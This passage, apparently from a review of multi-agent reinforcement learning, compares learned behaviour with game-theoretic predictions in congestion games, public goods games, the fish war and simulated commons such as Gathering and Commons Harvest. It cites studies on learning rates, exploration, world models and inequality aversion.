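A smaller step size lowers a, so any fixed population will settle if its steps are small enough. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) proves results of this kind for congestion games with many resources. If the learners' average regret, weighted toward early rounds, goes to zero, their average play approaches the set of equilibria. Their actual play may not converge, but it does for some algorithms, including a version of multiplicative weights called Hedge, if the step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable pace.

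But this can take a long time. If the 3,000 drivers use a step size of 1/√n on day n, a is 60/√n, and the even split is unstable for the first 225 days. With 30,000 drivers on the same roads, it is unstable for 22,500 days, or about 62 years. A simulation can run for that long, but a road network would probably change before then. Chotibut and colleagues also show that if the population grows in proportion to √n, a does not fall, and the traffic can stay chaotic forever even though the steps shrink to zero.

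They also cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues of devices choosing between wireless networks. With only 20 devices and three networks, multiplicative weights and a variant that observes only the chosen network failed to settle and performed worse than simple greedy rules.

Agents can also adjust their step size as they learn. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023), agents compare the average past costs of two roads, taking large steps when the costs are similar and smaller ones when one road is clearly better. The paper proves that chaos persists in large populations. Its step sizes never fall below a fixed positive minimum, so this result doesn't contradict the convergence proof for steps that shrink to zero.

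### Q-learners and a tempting shortcut

The two-road drivers know how long both trips took, whereas a standard Q-learner knows only about the route it chose. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, study such learners in a game based on the Braess paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone's trip longer. There are two outer routes, up and down, and a shortcut that combines the congestible half of each. If shares u, d and s of the agents take the three routes, the trip times are

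- up: 1 + u + s
- down: 1 + d + s
- shortcut: 1 + s

The shortcut is never slower than the other routes. At the equilibrium the paper uses, every agent takes the shortcut and every trip has a travel time of 2. At the social optimum, half the agents go up and half go down, and every trip has a travel time of 1.5.

The simulations used 100 Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds and a constant exploration rate of 0.01. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and each setting had 40 runs. In many settings, the agents did not settle at equilibrium or anywhere else. The average trip time repeatedly dropped suddenly from near 2 towards the optimum, then climbed gradually back. Carissimo and colleagues compare this to Edgeworth cycles, in which competing firms undercut each other step by step until one of them suddenly raises its price.

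The cause is a delay in learning, as in the spontaneous coupling between two Q-learners. When everyone takes the shortcut, all three routes have a travel time of 2, so an agent loses nothing by leaving, and small errors in its estimates can send it elsewhere. Once many agents have left, the shortcut is the quickest route again. But an agent on an outer route discovers this only by trying the shortcut at random, so the agents drift back slowly.

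The learning rate changes the shape of the cycles. At a rate of 0.7, the cycles were short, with a sharp drop followed by a steady climb. At 0.01, the agents spent long periods near the equilibrium between drops. Average trip times were lowest at learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8.

Carissimo and colleagues then let agents also update their estimates for the routes they hadn't taken. Faster updates made the agents' estimates more accurate but the average trip longer. When agents updated all three estimates at the same rate, the cycles disappeared and play settled at the equilibrium.

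### When designers choose the settings

Suppose a different company designs each agent and wants its own agent to have short trips. Carissimo and colleagues treat the choice of learning rate as a game between these designers. They gave every agent the same rate, changed one agent's rate, and compared that agent's trip time with the population's average.

When everyone else used a learning rate of 0.6, close to the best rate for the group, the best reply was about 0.01. Fast learners change routes often, which makes trip times noisy, and a slow learner averages out the noise. When everyone else used a rate below 0.05, the best reply was a high rate, such as 0.5, because a fast learner could exploit slow changes in traffic. The pattern was similar for the exploration rate. No single rate was a best reply to itself, so the designers' game has no equilibrium in which they all choose the same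 setting and stick to it.

The paper concludes that at an equilibrium between designers, the agents' settings would differ and their trips would be little or no better than at the equilibrium of the road game. The experiments support the claim about settings more directly than the claim about trips, since they changed one agent at a time and didn't compute the mixture of settings that designers would end up with. The evidence about information is stronger. Agents always gained by using feedback about the routes they hadn't taken, and widespread use of this feedback pushed the population back to equilibrium.

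### Learners of unequal speed

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies two groups of 100 Q-learners that start from different places and travel to the same destination. Unlike in the previous study, the learners gradually explored less over 10,000 rounds. One of the networks is a Braess game with a shortcut, where the travel time is again 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

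When both groups learned at the same rate, total travel time settled between the equilibrium and the optimum, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, with the average rate fixed at 0.2, the faster group still had shorter trips at the end. Total travel time hardly changed, so the inequality can't be detected from that measure alone.

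The advantage of slow learning in the designers' game, which this seems to contradict, arose when one agent faced a population of very fast learners. When the others learned slowly, the lone agent did better by learning fast. With a ratio of five to one, the slower group's rate here is about 0.07, close to the range in which the lone agent gained by learning faster. The fading exploration also makes the traffic less noisy, which removes part of the benefit of slow learning.

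The paper's second network is a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro at three stages of its development. The equilibrium is also the social optimum at each stage. With equal learning rates, total travel time eventually reached the equilibrium level. With unequal rates, it also did so in the first two stages, though sometimes only after thousands of rounds. But in the second stage, when passengers from the east learned faster than those from the west, the western passengers had longer trips than the equilibrium predicts. In the third stage, which adds a hypothetical new line, total travel time sometimes stayed above the equilibrium level.

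### A public goods game with a way out

Persistent cycles also occur when agents pay into a pool. *Learning to play public good games* (Bladon and Galla, 2011) gives agents in the linear game a third option, which is to stay out and receive a fixed 0.5. Each contributor pays in 1, the contributions are multiplied by 1.8, and the total is shared among the agents who take part.

With three agents, this creates a cycle of best responses. If the other two contribute, an agent earns 1.2 by free-riding and 0.8 by contributing. If the other two free-ride, it earns nothing by free-riding too and 0.5 by staying out. If the other two stay out, it earns 0.8 by contributing alone.

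The agents learn by a rule related to Roth-Erev. At each update, they forget a fraction λ of their score for each option and add what that option would have earned on average since the last update, whether or not they chose it. They then choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × score). Bladon and Galla first removed chance by assuming infinitely many rounds between updates. With β = 0.1, three agents settled down at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.0001, they cycled, and contributing, free-riding and staying out each became most common in turn. At λ = 0.0000001, the cycles were so wide that the agents chose one option almost exclusively before moving to the next.

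The agents' scores would stop changing at a logit equilibrium with temperature λ/β, so slower forgetting brings this resting point closer to a Nash equilibrium. But in this game, if the agents forget too slowly, they no longer reach the resting point.

Randomness makes cycles even more common. At λ = 0.005, agents settled down when their learning involved no randomness, but kept oscillating when they updated after a limited number of rounds. They saw only a sample of what the others did, and random errors in that sample repeatedly pushed them away from the resting point. The oscillations were smaller in groups of four and five than in groups of three.

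### What theory can guarantee

Several proofs show that learning settles, but only under special conditions. One condition is that the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any agent that deviates alone does worse. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study Q-learners that remember a limited number of rounds of a repeated game. If their Q-values start close enough to those of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, and their learning rates are low enough and shrink over time, the actions they rank highest will very probably always match that equilibrium.

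This result is local, so it doesn't establish whether agents with other starting values would ever get close to an equilibrium. For patient agents, it also covers equilibria with payoffs close to almost any that the folk theorem allows.

Neither road game has a strict equilibrium, in which any agent that switched alone would do worse. At the even split, both roads take equally long, and when everyone takes the shortcut in the Braess game, the other routes take just as long as the shortcut. In the linear public goods game, contributing nothing is a strict equilibrium, which helps explain why mutual defection was so stable.

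A second condition is enough exploration. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, analyse Q-learners that choose by temperature and take infinitely small learning steps. In any game with N agents, they converge to a unique logit equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds

δ × (N − 1)

where δ is the most that one agent can change another's reward by switching actions. In the four-agent linear game with a return of 0.4, δ is 0.4, so the temperature must exceed 1.2. At that temperature, the agents contribute 38 percent of the time, far from the Nash prediction of zero. The guarantee therefore costs a lot of accuracy. It is also much stricter than this game needs, because the gap of 0.6 between keeping and paying never changes and the agents would settle at any temperature.

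The required temperature grows with the number of agents. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) improves on this for network games, in which each agent's payoff is a sum of separate two-player games with its neighbours. In these games, the required temperature depends on the strength of the interactions and the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so a ring of 10,000 agents needs no more exploration than a ring of 10. This helps less with a common pool, because everyone who shares it affects everyone else.

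These two results assume infinitely small steps. So does the known result that Q-learners converge at any positive temperature in games with a potential, which include congestion games. The 3,000 drivers fail to settle because their steps are large enough to overshoot the point where the potential is lowest.

### When unsettled play pays

Whether agents lose by failing to settle depends on how good the equilibrium is. In the two-road game, the equilibrium is the best possible outcome, so any departure from it makes the average trip longer. In the Braess game, the average trip takes 1 + u² + d² + s, which never exceeds its equilibrium value of 2, so cycling cannot lengthen it. The equilibrium is also the worst outcome in the linear public goods game, where the group earns least when nobody contributes.

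Many games lie between these extremes, and in them fluctuations can themselves lower earnings. In the square-root game, the agents that swung between total payments of 16 and zero paid an average total of 8, which is closer to the optimum than the equilibrium total of 4. They still earned slightly less than at equilibrium, because they lost more from the fluctuations than they gained from the higher average. If they had paid a total of 8 in every round, they would have earned about 29.3 each instead of 26.

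The paper by Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras also reports that learners that never settle outperform the equilibrium if their average play converges to it. The 3,000 drivers meet that condition, yet their trips are 22 minutes longer than at equilibrium. The difference again comes from step size. When learners of this type take infinitely small steps and don't explore, their average regret shrinks to zero, so in the long run they do about as well as if they had always taken the best single action. The drivers' regret stays at 22 minutes per trip for as long as the cycle lasts.

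## What happens when the pool itself can grow or collapse?

An agent that shares a fish stock can have a selfish reason to hold back even if nobody would punish it for taking too much, because the fish it leaves will breed and it will catch some of their offspring. The other agents will catch some of the offspring too, which weakens that reason. A prediction for this kind of pool has to account for both effects, and the one-round equilibrium ignores them.

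When the stock can grow or collapse, economists usually use a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each agent's choice depends only on the current state, here the size of the stock, and no agent could do better with a different rule, whatever the size of the stock. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) explains that such an equilibrium is always subgame-perfect. This means that if an agent takes too much by mistake, the same rules are still best responses at the smaller stock. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) adds that an agent can't gain from remembering the past as long as the others react only to the current stock.

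### The fish war

The best-known example comes from Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*. Two countries fish the same stock. If the stock is x and they catch c_1 and c_2, next year's stock is

(x − c_1 − c_2)^α

Here α is a growth exponent between 0 and 1, not a learning rate. Without fishing, the stock settles at 1. A country's payoff each year is the logarithm of its catch. The discount factor is β, written as γ in the Q-learning formula.

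Suppose both countries always catch fixed shares of the stock. If next year's stock is 1 percent larger, next year's catch is 1 percent larger, the catch after that is about α percent larger, the next about α² percent, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to 1 / (1 − αβ) times the gain from a single 1 percent larger catch. Leaving 1 percent more fish in the water raises next year's stock by only α percent, and the benefit comes a year later, so it is worth αβ / (1 − αβ) times as much as catching 1 percent more today. With logarithmic payoffs, a country does best to divide the fish the other country doesn't catch in that proportion, taking the fraction 1 − αβ and leaving the fraction αβ.

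If αβ is 0.5, each country takes half of what the other leaves. The two rules fit together when each country catches a third of the stock, because a third is half of the remaining two thirds. In general, the equilibrium leaves this fraction of the stock in the water:

αβ / (2 − αβ)

Two countries that cooperate act like a single owner and leave a fraction αβ of the stock, which is half in the example, so each catches a quarter. This isn't an equilibrium. If one country catches a quarter, the other does best to catch half of the remaining three quarters, or 37.5 percent of the stock.

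The table follows an unfished stock for β = 0.9 and α = 5/9, which makes αβ equal to 0.5.

| Year | Stock at equilibrium | Catch per country | Stock with cooperation | Catch per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.181 | 0.68 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.129 | 0.55 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.107 | 0.49 | 0.122 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.084 | 0.42 | 0.105 |

At equilibrium, the countries catch more for two years and less in every year after that. They end up with a larger share of a smaller stock, and their long-run catch is 20 percent lower.

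Countries that ignored the future would leave none of the stock. A researcher who used the one-round equilibrium as the benchmark would therefore mistake agents that leave a third of it for cooperators, although they are exactly at the Markov perfect equilibrium.

The shortfall grows with the number of countries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) restates the game for any number N of countries. When αβ is 0.5, the same best-response rule leaves 1 / (N + 1) of the stock at equilibrium, a fifth for four countries and an eleventh for ten. The cooperative plan leaves half however many countries there are.

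### What the agents can observe

Amir and Nannerup compare this equilibrium with one in which the countries commit at the start to a catch for every future year and can't observe the stock. These countries leave a fraction αβ of the stock, as in the cooperative plan.

The difference comes from how the other country reacts. When countries respond to the stock, a country that leaves extra fish knows its rival will see a larger stock next year and catch a third of the increase. If the rival's catches are already fixed, the whole increase goes to the country that left the fish. This result depends on the countries affecting each other only through the stock. It would not generally hold if a large catch by one country also lowered the price of the other's fish, for example.

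Memory can also help. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies countries that follow a cooperative plan until either breaks it, then return permanently to the Markov perfect equilibrium. For some values of α and β, including those in the table, this threat is enough to support the full cooperative plan. Countries with memory could then leave any fraction from a third to a half and still be at an equilibrium.

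Even agents without memory can have several equilibria. *All Symmetric Equilibria in Differential Games With Public Goods* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2020) derives every symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium of a game about investing in a public good, with climate change as the example. Only one has strategies that vary smoothly with the state, without jumps, and it is worse for everyone than any of the others. A researcher who computes only the smooth equilibrium could therefore mistake a better equilibrium for a departure from equilibrium.

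### When equilibrium destroys the stock

The stock in the fish war always settles above zero, because a small stock grows very fast. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock whose size next year is *a* times what the countries leave. In that case, cooperating countries leave a fraction β of the stock, and countries at equilibrium leave β / (2 − β).

With β = 0.9, these fractions are 90 and about 82 percent. If a is 1.15, the stock grows by 3.5 percent a year under cooperation and doubles in 20 years. At equilibrium it shrinks by about 6 percent a year, and 30 percent of it is left after 20 years. The stock grows under cooperation but shrinks at equilibrium whenever a is between 1/β and (2 − β)/β, or between 1.11 and 1.22 in this example. Below this range even cooperating countries run the stock down, and above it the stock grows at equilibrium too. (The paper swaps the growth rates for the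 two cases.)

So a collapse doesn't show that agents have failed to reach an equilibrium, and a healthy stock doesn't show that they are cooperating.

### A pool with a good and a degraded state

Geng and colleagues study a simpler kind of changing pool, in which groups of k agents play the linear public goods game. The multiplier is r_A in a good state and a lower value, r_B, in a degraded state. After each round in the good state, the pool degrades with a probability equal to the share of agents who didn't contribute. It recovers only after a round in which everyone contributes. Agents see the current state but not what the others did.

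When exploration is rare, contributing in both states is stable if

k < r_A + γ × (r_A − r_B)

provided that γ × (r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is 4.35, which allows groups of four but not five.

The formula compares what an agent saves by not contributing with what it risks. In the good state, an agent in a group of four gets back 0.75 of each unit it contributes, so it saves 0.25 by keeping the unit. But keeping it degrades the pool with probability 1/4. Because the others keep contributing, the pool recovers after one round at the lower multiplier. The agent loses 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 if the pool degrades, so its expected loss is about 0.34, more than it saves. In a group of five, the agent saves 0.4 and its expected loss is only 0.27.

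The side condition concerns the degraded state, where a single agent that doesn't contribute is certain to prevent recovery, a loss of 1.35. An agent gains at most 1 by keeping its unit, so a loss of at least 1 is enough to make it contribute in a group of any size. If the loss is below 1, the group must also be smaller than r_B / (1 − γ × (r_A − r_B)).

With a multiplier of 3, the changing pool makes full contribution stable in the good state only for groups of four. Groups of three or fewer don't face a dilemma even in that state. Greater patience wouldn't help a group of five, because the limit on group size stays below 4.5 at any discount factor.

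Agents don't need to react to one another here, because those who don't contribute lose out when the pool shrinks. In the repeated games where the pool didn't change, contributing regardless of what had happened before was never stable.

Other outcomes are also stable, such as nobody ever contributing. Another is that everyone contributes in the good state and nobody does in the degraded state, which is stable in this example for groups of up to 20. A degraded pool then never recovers, so agents have much more to lose. But this arrangement breaks down easily when agents explore. At an exploration rate of 0.01, random moves alone would degrade the pool after about 200 rounds on average, and it would recover only if all 20 agents contributed at random in the same round.

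Because actions depend only on the state, these stable outcomes are also Markov perfect equilibria, so they can be compared directly with how learners behave in Geng and colleagues' simulations. The simulations used 105 Q-learners in overlapping groups, with multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.999, which puts the limit at about 4.4. All agents started with a higher value for not contributing than for contributing. Over 100 runs, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

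The gradual decline fits the direction of the formula, but it is weak evidence for a sharp limit between four and five. The formula also covers only whether agents would keep contributing once they had started. To start, they had to leave another stable outcome, and Geng and colleagues attribute this to chance. Agents that belonged to fewer groups averaged fewer experiences in each update, so their estimates fluctuated more, and they reached cooperation sooner.

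### Learners in simulated fisheries

For harvested stocks the evidence is thinner. There seems to be no study that sets learned harvests beside a computed Markov perfect equilibrium.

The nearest match is *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), which compares learners with the best policy that all agents could follow at once. After each step, an agent is told only whether all the agents chose the same action, and it updates its estimates only if they did. It therefore learns what happens when everyone acts as it does. Agents in large groups share their random moves, since separate ones would hardly ever match. In a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents, this method found the best common policy and kept the stock alive with equal catches. In the fish war, the best common policy would be the cooperative plan, which isn't an equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that other agents could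 exploit its learners.

Some learners keep a stock healthy because they are rewarded for it. In one experiment, groups of up to 15 Q-learners chose how much effort to put into harvesting over 5,000 rounds. Half of an agent's reward depended on whether it made a profit or a loss, and the other half on whether the stock rose or fell. The stock settled near the level at which the widest range of efforts was both profitable and sustainable. But the equilibrium for profit-maximising agents doesn't apply to these learners, because a larger profit didn't earn them a larger reward. The stock could still collapse if harvesting was very cheap, and in the larger groups agents no longer made a profit.

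In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained between 2 and 64 PPO agents and rewarded each one only for its own catch. At every step, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 1. Its catch was that effort times the stock, divided by twice the stock's unfished level. Agents observed only their own last effort and catch, but the ratio of catch to effort indicated how large the stock had been.

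In the paper's baseline, every agent fishes at maximum effort, which is the equilibrium for agents that ignore the future. A small stock multiplies by about 2.7 per step, so it survives only if the agents take less than 63 percent of it each time. In one setting with four agents, maximum effort would have emptied the stock in a single step. The learners fished at an average effort of about 40 percent, and the stock survived.

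Agents that care about the future have a selfish reason to hold back, so this apparent cooperation may be self-interest. As a rough benchmark, the table applies the paper's growth formula to agents that each keep their effort constant and want the highest average catch once the stock has settled.

| Effort per agent | Settled stock, compared with the unfished level | Catch per agent per step |
|---|---|---|
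| 34% (social optimum) | 76% | 0.131 |
| 40% (learners) | 60% | 0.120 |
| 43% (equilibrium) | 49% | 0.104 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

The learners' effort is closer to this equilibrium than to the optimum, so most of their restraint can be explained without cooperation. This isn't a full Markov perfect equilibrium, because an agent might do better by varying its effort with the stock, but it is still a better guide to the learners' behavior than assuming maximum effort.

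### Taking turns

Danassis and colleagues then showed the agents a number that cycled regularly, like the day of the week, and was unrelated to the fish. With four agents, two learned to fish on odd numbers and the other two on even numbers. In a run with two agents and a cycle of three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on two of the numbers and both rested on the third.

The researchers repeated each setting eight times. On average, the signal raised the group's total catch by 258 percent and widened the range of stock levels at which agents could fish sustainably by 46 percent. The 258 percent average includes gains of up to 3,306 percent, because a group that wipes out its stock early without the signal catches very little. Where fish were plentiful, the signal eventually made a difference of less than 10 percent.

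Without a signal, agents that act independently will sometimes fish heavily at the same time. The signal lets them coordinate without communicating, and it changes the equilibrium prediction because strategies can now depend on the signal's value. Danassis and colleagues relate this to correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. The results show that agents took turns, but not that an agent would have lost by fishing out of turn. The results also depend on the algorithm, since DDPG, another actor-critic method, never found a sustainable policy with or without the signal.

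### Agents that predict the pool

An agent that learns about collapse only by causing it may deplete a pool it would benefit from preserving. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) test whether it helps agents to learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will change.

Two agents shared a patch of apples in a grid world. Apples regrew faster when more uneaten apples were nearby, and never regrew once the patch was empty. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed the other for a while. All agents trained for 2,000 episodes. Agents using DreamerV2, which learns a world model and trains its policy on that model's predictions, sustained the patch. When one apple was left, they waited for others to grow. Agents using PPO or R2D2, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, kept depleting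 it.

An agent that eats the last apple loses all its future apples, so even a selfish agent can have a reason to wait. The world models also predicted attacks on the other agent, and an agent that has removed its rival can leave apples to grow without losing them. The patch may therefore have lasted as much because agents drove their rivals away as because they shared. Ríos and colleagues don't compute an equilibrium, and Perolat (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argues that standard game theory can't provide one for environments like this. The experiment shows that a world model helped agents avoid a collapse that hurt them both, but without a computed equilibrium it can't show whether either group was near one.

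### A resource spread over space

Learning can also make a group worse off without depleting anything. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) place 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators always produce a resource where they stand, and defectors never do. All agents consume the resource and suffer from crowding. They use Q-learning only to decide whether to stay or move to a neighbouring patch, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents learn to contribute.

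The table gives average results from ten runs of 200 training episodes. Total payoff is the benefit minus the crowding cost and a fixed production cost of 448.

| Who learns where to move | Total payoff | Benefit from the resource | Crowding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,199 | 2,998 | 352 |
| Only defectors | 2,205 | 2,997 | 344 |
| Both, at equal rates | 1,977 | 3,001 | 576 |
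| Only cooperators | 1,759 | 3,066 | 858 |

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches, where they clustered. Total production is the same wherever they stand, so clustering hardly raised the total benefit, but it more than doubled the losses from crowding when only cooperators learned. These groups may not have settled. In longer runs where both types learned at the same rate, the total payoff had fallen to 1,587 by episodes 1,400 to 1,600.

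An agent that joins a crowded patch reduces the payoffs of everyone already there, but its own reward reflects only its share of the crowding. To test whether this explains the loss, Zhang and Zhao subtracted the reduction in others' payoffs from each agent's reward during training, then measured the original payoffs. After 200 episodes, the total payoff rose from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as with random movement, when both types learned at equal rates. When only cooperators learned, it rose from 1,759 to 2,038, recovering about 63 percent of the loss.

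## What do deep reinforcement learning agents do in simulated commons?

The fish war describes a fishery by a single number, the size of the stock. Simulated commons are more like video games. Agents walk around a grid, see only the part of the map near them, and choose small moves such as stepping, turning or firing a beam. Their learning is called "deep" because they use neural networks. Nobody can calculate the equilibria of these games, because a strategy has to specify a move for every view an agent might have of the map, so the predictions come from simplified versions of each game.

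### Three worlds and their predictions

In Gathering, the two-agent game from the first section, apples always grow back, so the agents can't destroy the supply. But an agent can remove its rival with the beam and collect alone for a while. When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which theory predicts that both agents attack. If apples return faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by attacking, and theory predicts that neither will.

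In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster near other apples, and a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends, usually after 1,000 steps. The apple patch that agents with world models sustained has the same kind of regrowth. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Perolat sets out the standard prediction that agents will keep picking as long as one more apple is worth more to them than their own share of the damage to the stock, and that the orchard will therefore collapse.

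The strength of this temptation depends on the regrowth rate. Suppose a patch has one apple left and twelve empty cells close enough to regrow. In Perolat's version, each cell regrows with probability 0.01 per step, so agents that spare the last apple can pick an average of 0.12 new ones per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the usual choice in these studies, those future apples are worth 11.9 apples today, so a single owner should wait. But if twelve agents share the new apples equally, each agent's share is worth 0.99 apples, slightly less than eating the last apple now.

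The table repeats the calculation for two later versions of the game, one from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) and one from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine games for testing learning agents. The last column counts all new apples over 1,000 steps, without discounting later ones.

| Version | Agents | Regrowth chance per cell | Worth to a sole owner | Worth to each agent if shared | Each agent's share without discounting |
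|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat | 12 | 1% | 11.9 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 0.5% | 5.9 | 1.19 | 12 |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

These figures understate the value of restraint, because a patch with more apples grows faster. They also assume that nobody else eats the last apple. If a rival is about to eat it, an agent gains nothing by sparing it, so stripping a patch is a best response to others who would strip it.

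It is less clear whether restraint is a best response when everyone else shows restraint. When Guo and colleagues compared total rewards, an agent in Commons Harvest did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, which suggests a second, better equilibrium. But agents train on discounted rewards, which can change the result. In the last row, sparing the last apple is worth more than eating it if all 1,000 steps count equally, but much less than eating it at a discount factor of 0.99. A group that eats all its apples may therefore be doing well on the discounted rewards it was trained to maximize, even though it scores badly on the total rewards researchers measure.

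In Clean Up, the apples grow in an orchard and waste collects in a river some distance away. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, give the rule for their simulated agents. If a fraction f of the river is polluted, the chance that an apple grows back is

0.03 × (0.32 − f) / 0.32

per step, and zero once f reaches 0.32. New waste appears in about half of all steps. An agent that cleans earns nothing for it and loses time in the orchard, while everyone can eat the apples that result. By analogy with the linear public goods game, nobody should clean and no apples should grow. The analogy is imperfect, though, because one agent's cleaning can decide whether apples grow at all, as in a threshold game.

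### Scarcity and skill in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learners for 40 million steps. They varied how long apples took to return and how long a hit removed an agent from the game, then measured how often agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early, and when firing rates changed later in training, they nearly always rose.

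This broadly matches the incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

Agents also fired more when they were set to value the future more. In Gathering, an agent spends time aiming now to collect more apples later, so an agent that values the future more has more reason to attack. One might expect the opposite from repeated games, where patience helps to sustain cooperation.

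Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that small networks couldn't learn it as well. They found the reverse in Wolfpack, a hunting game in which two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Cooperation is harder to learn than hunting alone there, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so you couldn't see this difference from a payoff table alone. The effect of network size also means that two agents who rarely fire at each other in Gathering may simply not have learned to do it well.

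### An orchard that collapses and recovers

Perolat first trained a single deep Q-learner in a small orchard. It came close to the best possible policy, picking apples without exhausting them. The algorithm can therefore learn to limit its harvest when one agent bears all the consequences of overharvesting.

Groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents moved largely at random, and the orchard stayed healthy because they collected apples too slowly to strip it. They tried the beam, found no benefit in it and mostly stopped using it. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the orchard in every episode. At the worst point, it was bare after about 500 steps, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training.

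From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered. The agents had learned to remove a rival for 25 steps when apples were scarce and take the apples it would have eaten. They then began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the orchard had time to regrow, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game, also attributes the recovery to agents excluding rivals rather than to voluntary restraint.

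Neither the results at episode 1,200 nor the final harvest alone describes the finished policies well. A researcher who stopped at episode 1,200 would have seen the predicted tragedy, and one who looked only at the final harvest might have reported cooperation. Perolat compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, late in training, and found that using it earned an agent more reward however many others used it. In this simplified game with two choices, the equilibrium was therefore for every agent to use the beam. The group would have earned the most reward if seven agents had not used it.

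The recovery depended on agents' ability to remove rivals with the beam. Without it, Perolat's agents still often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained two self-interested actor-critic agents in a version where the beam fines its target instead of removing it. Their harvest also rose and then fell, but settled far below its peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

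### Territory

If exclusion protects the stock, an agent that can keep others out of a patch should conserve it, as an owner would. To test this, Perolat gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map, drove the others away and kept its apples growing. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map and earned less.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the apples into regions. Incomes were most unequal where each region had only one entrance, since an agent could guard it easily. The first agent to learn to do so took a large share of the apples. Its lead eventually disappeared on a map with equally rich regions, but the others never caught up on a map where one region was richer. With extra entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage.

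A matrix game with the choices "harvest" and "hold back" cannot represent the strategy of defending a patch. An agent that does this is harvesting, holding back and fighting at once, and all three can serve its own interest. The orchard may survive because agents have effectively divided the commons into private property.

### Changing what agents want

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five self-interested actor-critic agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The agents could punish each other with a beam, but couldn't use it to remove anyone from the orchard. Each hit lowered the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

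The researchers then gave agents a dislike of inequality. An agent's reward became

own reward − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which it is ahead

using a running total of recent rewards, since agents rarely eat at the same moment. The paper calls the first penalty envy and the second guilt.

Guilt worked in Clean Up, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent with more apples than the others could reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produced apples for the others to eat. Envy worked in Commons Harvest, where even one envious agent among five could protect the orchard by fining agents that picked too much. But the fines used up much of what the group gained.

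The timing of these penalties mattered as much as their size, and the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. A self-interested agent has to connect an apple it eats now with a bare patch hundreds of steps later, whereas the guilt and envy penalties come almost at once. The original agents may therefore have failed partly because they couldn't learn the long-term consequences of their actions, and not only because of their incentives.

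These agents cooperated because their reward had been changed, not out of self-interest, and the cooperation broke down in a later test. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave the same kind of inequality aversion to seven agents in Commons Harvest. The agents nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total reward fell to −1,935. In Clean Up, a strong enough penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating.

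### Plain self-interest in recent tests

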